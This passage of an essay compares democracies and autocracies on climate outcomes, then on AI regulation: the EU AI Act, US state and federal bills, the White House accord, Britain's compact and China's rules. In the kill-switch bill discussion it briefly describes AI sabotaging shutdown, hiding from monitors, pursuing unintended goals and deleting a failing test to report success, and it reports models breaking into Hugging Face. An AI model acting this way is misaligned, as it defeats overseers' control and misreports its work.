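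Senator Bernie Sanders has declared AI a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Only the president can legally do that, so Sanders's declaration has no more legal force than a town council's declaration of a climate emergency. He wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, both of which Congress could do by ordinary law.

Other proposals would create real powers. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", and California's government has also made recommendations. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that the latest state and federal proposals don't define what would trigger a shutdown, and that none is law yet. Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) adds that it is unclear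 who would decide and what they would shut off. Frazier's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make emergency powers normal before any emergency has happened.

This might happen under the wording of the July bill. A system can be "capable of" catastrophic harm for years without causing any, so the department could act on a general rise in capability as well as on an incident. An official who disliked a particular company, or wanted to protect its rivals, would have considerable discretion. The D.C. Circuit's test for power plants would be safer, because it would require the department to identify a particular risk and explain why it had to act immediately.

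Ackerman's timetable could also work well for an AI incident. The executive could shut a system down for a week, and the legislature would then have to vote to keep it off. But legislators would need to know what had happened, and most of the evidence would belong to the company or the security services. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency. For AI, those committees would also need access to the company's confidential test results. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the officials seeking emergency powers or the company seeking to restart its system.

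## Have democracies cut emissions more than autocracies?

To pass Mittiga's own test, authoritarian power over climate policy would need a reasonable chance of success. Researchers have compared the climate records of democracies and autocracies for more than twenty years, and *Exploring the democracy-climate nexus* (Lindvall and Karlsson, 2024) reviewed 72 of the resulting articles and book chapters. It found that democracies tended to adopt more climate policies, laws and regulations, but the evidence that they cut CO2 emissions more was weak. None of the 72 gave evidence that autocracies do better.

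### Why more laws don't always mean lower emissions

Political scientists call the policies a government enacts its *output*, and what happens afterwards, such as a fall in emissions, the *outcome*. A country can have stronger climate policies than another and still emit more per person. V-Dem's *Democracy is Good for Climate Ambitions* (2021), a brief from a Swedish institute that measures democracy, cites research linking a move from China's level of democracy to Canada's with 19% stronger commitments on climate policy. But Canada emits about 14 tonnes of CO2 per person a year, compared with about 9 in China.

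One reason is enforcement. The brief also cites a 2020 study by Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser, who found that a new climate law cut a country's emissions by 2.43% within three years where the rule of law was strong, and by 0.27% where it was weak. If the effects of separate laws compound, ten laws would cut emissions by about 22% where the rule of law is strong and by less than 3% where it is weak.

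Economic growth is another reason. Eskander and Fankhauser measured emissions relative to the size of the economy, so total emissions can rise even if every law works. China promised to cut its emissions per unit of gross domestic product (GDP) by 40 to 45% between 2005 and 2020, and by official figures it did slightly better. But its economy more than tripled over those years, and its emissions rose by more than three quarters.

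Shen (2024), in *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?*, adds a third stage, implementation, between output and outcome. Shen thinks an autocracy whose leaders care about the climate may produce good policies faster, because opponents have fewer ways to block them. But Shen argues, as do Lazar and Wallace, that it then has more trouble finding out whether local officials enforce those policies. It gets fewer complaints from residents and campaigners ("fire alarms" in political science), so it has to rely on costly inspections ("police patrols").

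China makes up for this with central environmental inspections. The first wave penalised 29,000 companies and held more than 18,000 officials accountable. Shen credits repeated campaigns with a lasting reduction in cheating on pollution rules. Cheating on carbon emissions may be harder to prevent. China's national carbon market, launched in 2021, depends on accurate emissions data from each company, but some of the contractors that local governments hired to check the data knowingly helped to fabricate it.

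Good enforcement doesn't guarantee lower emissions. Cement, steel and chemicals produce about 20% of global carbon emissions, and the technology to cut those emissions is still expensive. Shen argues that a country's ability to cut them depends more on its level of development than on who governs it.

### Pollution moved abroad

If a country closes a steelworks that emitted 2 million tonnes of CO2 a year and imports the same steel from an equally dirty foreign plant, its own emissions fall by 2 million tonnes but global emissions don't change. In *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies*, Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger (2025) used data on 161 countries from 1990 to 2015 to test whether such shifts make democracies look cleaner than they are.

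The researchers first estimated the greenhouse gases that other countries emitted in making each country's imports. They found that more democratic countries offshored more of these emissions, even after accounting for income and population. On V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, a rise from 0.22 to 0.86 was associated with an extra 17,690 tonnes of offshored emissions a year for the average trading partner, with an uncertainty range of 13,040 to 22,200.

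Among the more democratic countries, those that offshored heavily emitted about 1.75 tonnes less per person at home than those that offshored little. Among the less democratic countries, the difference was only about 0.75 tonnes. The difference associated with heavy offshoring was therefore about 1 tonne per person larger in the more democratic countries, with a range of 0.45 to 1.55 tonnes.

That is a large amount, but it is an association and may not be causal. The main models compare different countries in the same year, and a country with many imports and low emissions may never have had the dirty factories it is assumed to have moved abroad. The results held up when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries, which partly answers this concern. They did not estimate how much of democracies' better record would disappear if each country's total included the emissions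 from its imports.

V-Dem's brief cites a seemingly conflicting finding that offshoring explained only a small part of the fall in emissions in 18 rich democracies between 2005 and 2015. Most of the fall came from using a smaller share of fossil fuels in the energy mix and less energy overall. Both findings can be right, because Bernauer and colleagues mainly compared different countries, while the other researchers followed the same countries over a decade. A country may have low emissions partly because it imports its steel, and still cut them further by closing coal plants.

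### What happens when democracy declines

If democracy lowers emissions, countries that become less democratic should start to do worse. In *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025) looked for this effect in 160 countries between 1991 and 2022. They counted a country as backsliding when its score on V-Dem's index fell by at least 0.1. They then compared its record with an estimate of what that record would have been without backsliding, based on countries and years where none occurred.

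They found no detectable effect of backsliding on climate policymaking or emissions. In one of their main models, backsliding was associated with roughly 2% more new climate policies and 0.5% higher emissions per person, but neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Their standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals from about 6% fewer policies to 12% more, and from 0.5% lower emissions to 1.5% higher. A large, immediate jump in emissions is therefore unlikely, but a moderate change in lawmaking remains possible. The researchers also tried five other definitions of backsliding. Of the ten resulting estimates, one was significant at the 10% level, as would be expected by chance alone.

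The study's biggest limitation is that it counts the policies governments adopt but not the ones they repeal. A government that passed one climate law and scrapped five would get the same score as one that passed one and scrapped none. The data also end before Donald Trump's second term. The models control for the previous year's emissions, so they could miss a small effect that builds up over a decade. Bernauer and Böhmelt warn that a lack of evidence for an effect is not evidence that there is none.

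*Democracy, electoral systems and emissions* reports that democracies tend to emit less than non-democracies, but that countries that become more democratic do not get the same benefit. Perhaps democratic institutions take decades to affect power stations and housing. Or perhaps democracies have something else in common, such as wealth or low corruption, that explains most of the difference.

### Income, corruption and oil

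Lindvall and Karlsson conclude that a country's economic growth, income distribution, corruption and mix of energy sources affect its climate performance significantly more than its level of democracy does. In fast-growing developing countries, democracy does little to limit the emissions that come with growth.

India shows how hard such countries are to judge. Its emissions have grown by 3.5% a year over the past decade, far faster than those of most rich countries, but the average Indian still emits only about 2 tonnes a year. Researchers also disagree about whether India counts as a democracy. It holds competitive elections, but V-Dem has classed it as an "electoral autocracy" since 2021.

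Whether democracy helps at all seems to depend on corruption. The political scientist Marina Povitkina found in 2018 that more democratic countries had lower emissions if corruption was low, but the advantage faded where corruption was high. This fits Eskander and Fankhauser's finding about the rule of law, since a factory owner who can bribe an inspector has little reason to obey a climate law.

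Autocracies also differ greatly from one another. Kakenmaster's *The Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* compared 108 countries under authoritarian rule between 1990 and 2021. Oil and gas money helps rulers pay for police, bribes and welfare, so rulers who have it lose a lot by acting on climate change. On average, each extra $1,000 of oil and gas income per person was associated with about half a tonne more emissions per person.

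The size of this effect depended on how much power legislatures and other bodies had over the executive. The extra $1,000 was associated with 0.48 tonnes where they had very little power and 0.13 tonnes where they had a good deal. In Kuwait in 2009, for example, members of parliament forced the government to cancel contracts worth billions of dollars to expand oil refining. They were angry about alleged misuse of public money, not about the climate, but the expansion was still delayed.

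This finding counts against the idea that a ruler needs fewer checks to act on climate change, but it applies mainly to countries with a lot of oil and gas. Among autocracies with little of either, those with strong checks emitted slightly more on average (2.9 tonnes per person) than those with weak ones (2.5). Kakenmaster also left coal out of the measure of fossil wealth, so the results are of little use for judging China.

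Some democratic institutions seem to matter more than others, but researchers disagree about which. In *The Effects of Democratic and Nondemocratic Institutions on CO2 Emissions*, Escher and Walter-Rogg (2023) studied 66 democracies and 69 autocracies separately. In democracies, long-term emissions trends were better where civil society was more active and social groups had more equal access to power. In autocracies, local and regional democracy was associated with lower emissions, but the association was weaker where the military had a lot of influence.

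*The diverse impacts of democracy on greenhouse gas emissions* (2025), which covers more than 150 countries, reports that direct popular voting is the most effective feature of democracy for cutting emissions, well ahead of free expression or courts that constrain the executive. Escher and Walter-Rogg had expected referendums to have no clear effect, since voters may reject the cost of climate policy. Few countries hold many national referendums, so a handful, such as Switzerland, may strongly influence the paper's result.

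### Why both sides could cite the same research

Lazar and Wallace argued with Mittiga about this evidence in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2025, and both sides could find support in it. Of the four publications listed in the footnote that Lazar and Wallace used against Mittiga, only Povitkina's is a statistical study. The others are an exchange of book reviews, a magazine article and a work of political theory.

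Both sides could use Povitkina's result. Lazar and Wallace could point out that democracies do better when corruption is low, while Mittiga could point out that corruption seems to matter more than the type of regime. He also cited Shen on the importance of development, though Shen argues mainly from the case of China rather than from a statistical comparison of countries.

The two sides were also partly talking about different things. The research supports Lazar and Wallace on passing climate laws, but on cutting emissions, Mittiga is closer to the truth when he says that neither type of regime has a clear advantage. Similarly, Hafner-Burton and colleagues do not think regime type is the main constraint on climate policy. But Mittiga was wrong to call the existing studies "scant", since Lindvall and Karlsson had reviewed 72 of them the year before.

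Even specialists describe the evidence inconsistently. In May 2025, Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger called the debate over democracies' environmental performance unresolved. That December, Bernauer and Böhmelt called the evidence that democracies have better climate policies "quite robust".

### China, the United States and Britain

Most of these studies give Luxembourg as much weight as China, although global emissions depend far more on a few large countries than on the average country. Shen calculates that 13 authoritarian countries raised their share of global emissions from about 28% in 2000 to 45% in 2020, mainly because of China.

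Down To Earth's *Global GHG emissions set to hit all time high in 2025* (2025) gives projected totals for that year of 12.3 billion tonnes for China and 5 billion for the United States. Britain, where emissions have fallen fairly steadily for two decades, emits about 0.3 billion. The other figures here are approximate:

| Fossil CO2 | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in 2025 (billion tonnes) | 12.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
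| Tonnes per person | 9 | 14 | 4.5 |
| Tonnes per person, counting imports but not exports | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| Change in total since 2005 | more than doubled | down by a fifth | down by nearly half |

Of China, the United States and Britain, China emits by far the most in total and the United States emits the most per person. Britain's record looks much weaker when emissions from producing its imports are included, but even on that measure its emissions have fallen by around 30% since the mid-2000s, so it has not simply moved its pollution abroad.

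Year-to-year changes in emissions are very weak evidence about political systems. In 2025, American emissions were on course to rise by 1.9%, according to the Global Carbon Project (2025), and CICERO's *New figures confirm* (2025) names coal as the main cause. China's emissions hardly grew that year. For 2026, the Global Carbon Project expects American emissions to fall by more than China's, mainly because American coal use is dropping back after a year of cold weather and expensive gas. China's expected fall comes from oil, after the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Carbon Brief reports a projected drop of 4.6% in China's oil emissions, while its coal emissions are rising slightly. Ranking the two systems by their latest results would therefore favour China in 2025 and the United States in 2026.

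China added more than 400 gigawatts of solar and wind power in 2025, while the United States added around 50. Per person, China added about twice as much. The Global Carbon Project finds that China accounts for half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable power and electric vehicles.

China also keeps building coal plants. In 2024 it began construction on about 94 gigawatts of them, the most in a decade. Some are meant to run only when the wind drops or demand peaks, but their owners and provinces will have a reason to run them more often. The United States has not opened a large coal plant since 2013, and Britain, which got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012, closed its last one in 2024.

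American policy has been the least stable. In 2022 Congress passed the country's largest ever package of climate subsidies, and in 2025 it cut much of it. Each time, the vice-president had to break a tie in the Senate. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for most federal limits on them.

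Autocracies also change course, even without a change of leader. In April 2021 China's leader, Xi Jinping, promised to strictly control new coal power. When electricity ran short that autumn, the government told mines to dig more coal, and approvals of new coal plants roughly quadrupled the next year.

Britain's governments have wavered as well. In 2023 a Conservative government moved the ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, and its Labour successor moved it back. But emissions kept falling under both parties, helped by a tax on carbon from power stations, subsidies for offshore wind, gas to replace coal, and the decline of heavy industry. Other countries have cut emissions too. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while cutting their emissions significantly, up from 22 in the decade before.

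Britain is still cutting emissions too slowly. Its emissions have fallen by about 3% a year since 2005, while UNEP's path back to 1.5°C requires the whole world to cut by nearly 6% a year for a decade. No large democracy or autocracy has kept up that pace for long except during an economic collapse.

### What planning explains in China

Central planning contributed to China's clean energy boom. State banks lent cheaply, the state grid company built power lines from the deserts to the coast, and the government made clean technology a priority in successive five-year plans.

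But the boom was much bigger than the planners expected. In 2018 the government cut solar subsidies without warning because installation was growing too fast for its budget. Prices kept falling because private manufacturers were competing so hard, and companies were soon installing more panels than ever. In 2020 Xi set a goal of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030, and China passed it in 2024.

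Many early customers of China's solar factories were German. From 2000, a German law guaranteed high prices for solar power, which gave the factories a large market before there was much demand in China. So a democracy's subsidy helped start the Chinese industry that people now cite as proof of what an autocracy can do.

Much of the rest was *industrial policy*, in which governments support an industry while companies compete within it. Chinese cities and provinces gave land and loans to their favourite solar and battery firms. Many of these firms lost money, but together they made the technology cheap. Democracies can do this as well, and the United States tried to with its 2022 subsidies. But Congress began dismantling the American package after three years, while China's support has lasted about two decades. Such stability is a real advantage, but democracies can also provide it. Denmark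 has backed wind power since the 1970s under governments of the left and the right.

The best argument for central control in China's record concerns coal. In late 2014 Beijing let provinces approve new coal plants, and approvals roughly tripled within a year because provincial officials wanted the investment. Tighter central control would probably have prevented some of those plants. But the central government gave up that control itself, and officials wanted investment because Beijing had long promoted them for delivering economic growth.

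### Could a ruler devoted to the climate do better?

Researchers can't assign countries a type of government at random, so they have to separate the effect of democracy from the effects of things that usually come with it, such as wealth. Most rich countries are democracies, and rich countries can afford to replace coal plants and to import steel instead of making it. Statistical controls help, but there are few rich autocracies without oil to compare with rich democracies.

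The emissions figures from autocracies may also be too low. Researchers estimate national emissions largely from official energy statistics, and in 2015 China revised its coal use for some earlier years upwards by as much as 17%. Errors of this size matter when the effect in question is a percent or two.

The largest gap in the evidence is that no autocracy has ever made the climate its overriding goal. Shen argues that any authoritarian advantage depends on leaders who put climate change first and make that priority clear to every official. China's leaders began to take environmental protection seriously only after 2012, and they still weigh the climate against growth and energy security. None of the governments in the study of backsliding weakened democracy to close coal plants. Supporters of a green dictatorship can therefore fairly say that Saudi Arabia's emissions do not count against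 their idea, but they also have no successes to cite as evidence that it would meet Mittiga's requirement of a reasonable chance of success.

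## How fast have democracies acted on AI?

AI has no measured outcome like emissions, so any comparison has to rely on policy output: which rules governments have enacted, and when those rules took effect. Laws, company promises and draft bills often get similar headlines, but only the laws bind anyone:

| | Binding law | Voluntary | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024), applying in stages until August 2028 | Code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | – |
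| United States, federal | No law on frontier AI safety | 30-day model reviews (June 2026), White House accord (September 2026) | Several bills (2025–26) |
| American states | California and New York (2025), Illinois (2026) | – | California's shutdown power (November 2026) |
| Britain | No law on frontier AI safety | Model testing by a government institute (since 2023) | Manchester Compact (November 2026), a deferred domestic bill |
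| China | Rules on algorithms, AI-generated content and labels (2022–25) | Safety framework (2024, revised 2025) | General AI law (first planned in 2023) |

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal set stricter rules for riskier uses, so a program that ranks job applicants would face tougher requirements than a spam filter. It had no chapter on general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The EU's governments and Parliament added that chapter during negotiations, and the final law appeared in July 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

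The law applies in stages, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, began in February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents.

A 2026 amendment postponed the EU's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

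The amendment gives missing technical standards as one reason. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law, but most of them don't exist yet. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment only gave the EU more time.

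If METR's time horizon kept its recent pace, it would double four times during the 16-month postponement. But the postponed rules mostly concern discrimination and unsafe products. The duties for frontier models began on schedule, so the delay did little to weaken the EU's response to catastrophic risk. The amendment also added new bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* says they cover sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented and AI-generated images of child abuse.

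### American states, and attempts to overrule them

California's legislature passed a strict frontier AI bill in August 2024. It would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut their models down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said that it singled out the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of how people used models.

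In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its published plan but can't stop it from releasing a model.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California carries out its law to affect AI policy worldwide. That is plausible because several leading AI companies have their headquarters in California.

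Politicians in Washington spent much of this time trying to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure 99 to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 a draft from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The lawyer Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of the override.

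A Senate draft in September offered a similar trade. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies while overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December this approach had lost ground. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, none of which overrides stronger state laws.

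In this dispute, more central control would have meant less regulation. If the ten-year ban had passed, California probably could not have enforced SB 53, and Congress had no replacement for it. Ostrom's argument for many centres of decision therefore fits this case better than it fits the emissions of American cities, partly because so much of the AI industry is in one state.

### The White House accord

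According to Bullock, the Trump administration mostly dismissed national security worries about AI until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review (Obernolte and Trahan, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

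On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI of all kinds). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

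The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

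The last deadline falls only four months after the signing, but the companies could agree so quickly because they had promised so little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The terms set no date by which an auditor must finish an audit. Each company sets its own standards, so it can meet the January deadline with weak ones, and it breaks no law if it misses a deadline.

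The government also has little capacity to check the results. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

### The bills in Congress and California's plan

Several of the proposals that Congress was discussing in November 2026 had been made earlier. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most drastic one in September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Kornbluh adds that Sanders and Casar propose banning *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves its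 own successors.

The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The objection has some force, because software already beats people at many mental tasks and a court would need to know which ones count. A ban on recursive self-improvement would raise a similar problem. AI companies already use their models for research, so the law would have to distinguish a model that helps an engineer find a bug from one that designs its replacement.

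Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the July bill on shutdown powers, and they also want companies to keep a working off switch. The press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a federal power to shut down any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower, because the Department of Homeland Security could give an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred. It could not shut a system down merely because the system was capable of causing such harm.

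Four kinds of incident would count, as long as they happened outside structured testing:

- The AI sabotages an instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its makers or operators did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

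The last of these is very broad. A coding agent that deleted a failing test to report success might qualify. But the bill requires the department's response to be proportionate to the incident, and the response could be as mild as suspending one user's account. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. However, an order would have no expiry date, and Congress would receive a report but would not vote on the order. This is a much weaker check than Ackerman wanted on emergency powers.

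The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident. If a department first heard about an escaped system from such a report, it might be two weeks too late to switch it off.

The main new proposal in November was the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. According to the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety plans and incident reports, set civil penalties for violations, and create emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Kornbluh writes that government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use. Including internal use matters because a model can do damage before any customer has it, as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did.

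The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a draft bill about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues compare the draft bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval to release an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's draft. They find the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three.

California's proposal came from experts Newsom commissioned. Kornbluh says the proposal would require companies to prove that their off switches work and let the state order a dangerous model shut down. State-licensed auditors would monitor the largest companies continuously, and companies would have to report safety incidents. Newsom had vetoed a requirement for an off switch two years earlier. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether any of the proposal becomes law.

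### Britain's compact and its missing bill

Britain moved early on testing. In November 2023 it hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up a government institute to test frontier models, though companies choose whether to give it access. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but its government has not introduced a bill to impose them.

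On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. A parliamentary committee had called for a domestic AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come first.

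This order is defensible because most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese. But Britain could make rules for Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and for any company that sells AI in Britain. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so one reluctant member could block the compact, much as governments blocked the climate pact in Antalya. Ostrom warned against waiting for a global agreement before acting at home, and her warning applies to Burnham too if he is right that the tipping point is close.

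### China was faster, but at what?

China's internet regulator has acted much faster than the EU. Its rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its rules for deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023. It published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version took effect on 15 August. The EU's obligations for similar models took effect two years later.

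The Chinese rules mostly regulate what AI tells the public. Generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values", produce no content that could undermine the state, and respect privacy and intellectual property. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, models should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

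China's generative AI rules do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public there. A developer could therefore train a very dangerous model and run it internally without breaking the rules. China's AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding. The EU took longer to pass its law, but that law does more to address catastrophic risk.

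Enow argues that the EU's long deliberation produced protections against bias and rules on transparency and accountability that China's rapid deployment lacks. This slightly understates what China's regulators have done. Their 2022 rules let people switch off personalised recommendations and give delivery workers some protection from the algorithms that manage them. But these rules restrain companies much more than they restrain the state, and they offer little help to someone a police system has misidentified.

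Chinese lawmaking isn't always quick or free of industry influence either. The April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the regulator asked them only to take steps to improve its accuracy. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but later set it aside.

Democratic regulators can also act fast when they already have the power they need. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority blocked it under existing privacy law. OpenAI added age checks and new privacy controls, and the service returned within about a month. Users could read the regulator's reasons, and OpenAI could have challenged them in court.

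China's record is good evidence that an authoritarian government can control AI quickly when it feels threatened. Its rulers worried about political speech, so they regulated that first. A ruler who feared escaped AI systems as much might act against them just as fast, but citizens with that fear would have no way to make a ruler share it.

### The votes on data centres

American voters have been quicker than Congress to act on AI. On 3 November 2026 they voted against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire. Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

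These are sensible concerns, and voters could judge them without seeing secret test results. Each town was deciding about land it already controlled. Nobody had to define a dangerous model or wait for other towns to agree.

But the votes may do little about catastrophic risk. The United States has more than 19,000 cities and towns, so a company that can't build in one will usually find another. The measures also apply equally to a data centre that trains frontier models and one that stores hospital records. If hundreds of places passed them, a shortage of computers might slow frontier AI, but it would also slow many harmless uses, and some construction would move abroad. Climate policy has had the same leakage problem, and residents can use similar local powers to stop a wind farm.

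### What has caused the delays?

Democratic procedure explains part of the European delay, since 27 governments and an elected Parliament had to agree on the AI Act. But the standards bodies caused much of the later delay. Legislators took less than a year to pass the postponement after the Commission proposed it in November 2025.

Opponents in Congress can block a bill by not acting on it. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to require federal testing of the most advanced AI, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows no progress on the bill since the Senate sent it to a committee that same day. California's legislature also has committees and two chambers, but it passed SB 53 within nine months of the bill's introduction. One party controlled both chambers and the governor's office, though, which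 made agreement easier.

The AI industry has also influenced the timing and content of laws. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and later got much of what they wanted. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Some industry leaders do support regulation, though they may still prefer weak laws. Cappelletti notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, wanted more government oversight than Trump did.

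Rivalry between countries has had mixed effects on how fast democracies act. The EU defended its postponement partly as a way to protect European competitiveness, and Kornbluh reports that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. But rivalry also led to one of the fastest binding measures, the US Commerce Department's October 2022 restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main rules took effect within two weeks.

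In the United States, real disagreement about the danger is probably the main cause of delay, because politicians changed their positions when the evidence changed, even though committees and party rules stayed the same. After the Mythos announcement, an administration that had been fighting state safety laws began asking to review models before release. Several of the strongest bills followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach in July. Committees and party rules still matter, however, because eight months after Mythos no frontier safety bill had become federal law.

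Some of the disagreement is about what a law could achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and concludes that the most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. A dictator could order companies to run such tests immediately, but they could not comply until someone developed the methods.

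### Does slow lawmaking catch errors?

The AI Act is the best example of delay improving a law. If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal within a year, it would have had no chapter on the models that now cause the most concern. The FRONTIER Act also changed within months. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding duties on audits and incident reports. By 19 November, Trahan was proposing to keep any state law that was more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

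A rushed vote on the AI Kill Switch Act could miss gaps in what the bill covers. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. He and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the draft is dated eight days before the disclosure and is poorly suited to the breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, although the breach began in an internal test. The breach also involved an unreleased model, and the bill covers only AI that a company offers to others.

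The bill may also miss new models, because it applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the AI system in the previous calendar year. If "system" means a particular model, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the law might not cover it until at least 2028. The department could fix this by rule, or a committee could quickly amend the bill.

But time helps only if people use it to improve the law. Hawley's bill spent more than a year in committee without a recorded amendment or vote. The AI Act's standards were not ready despite long negotiations, and Raposo thinks the postponement left the Act's main faults in place.

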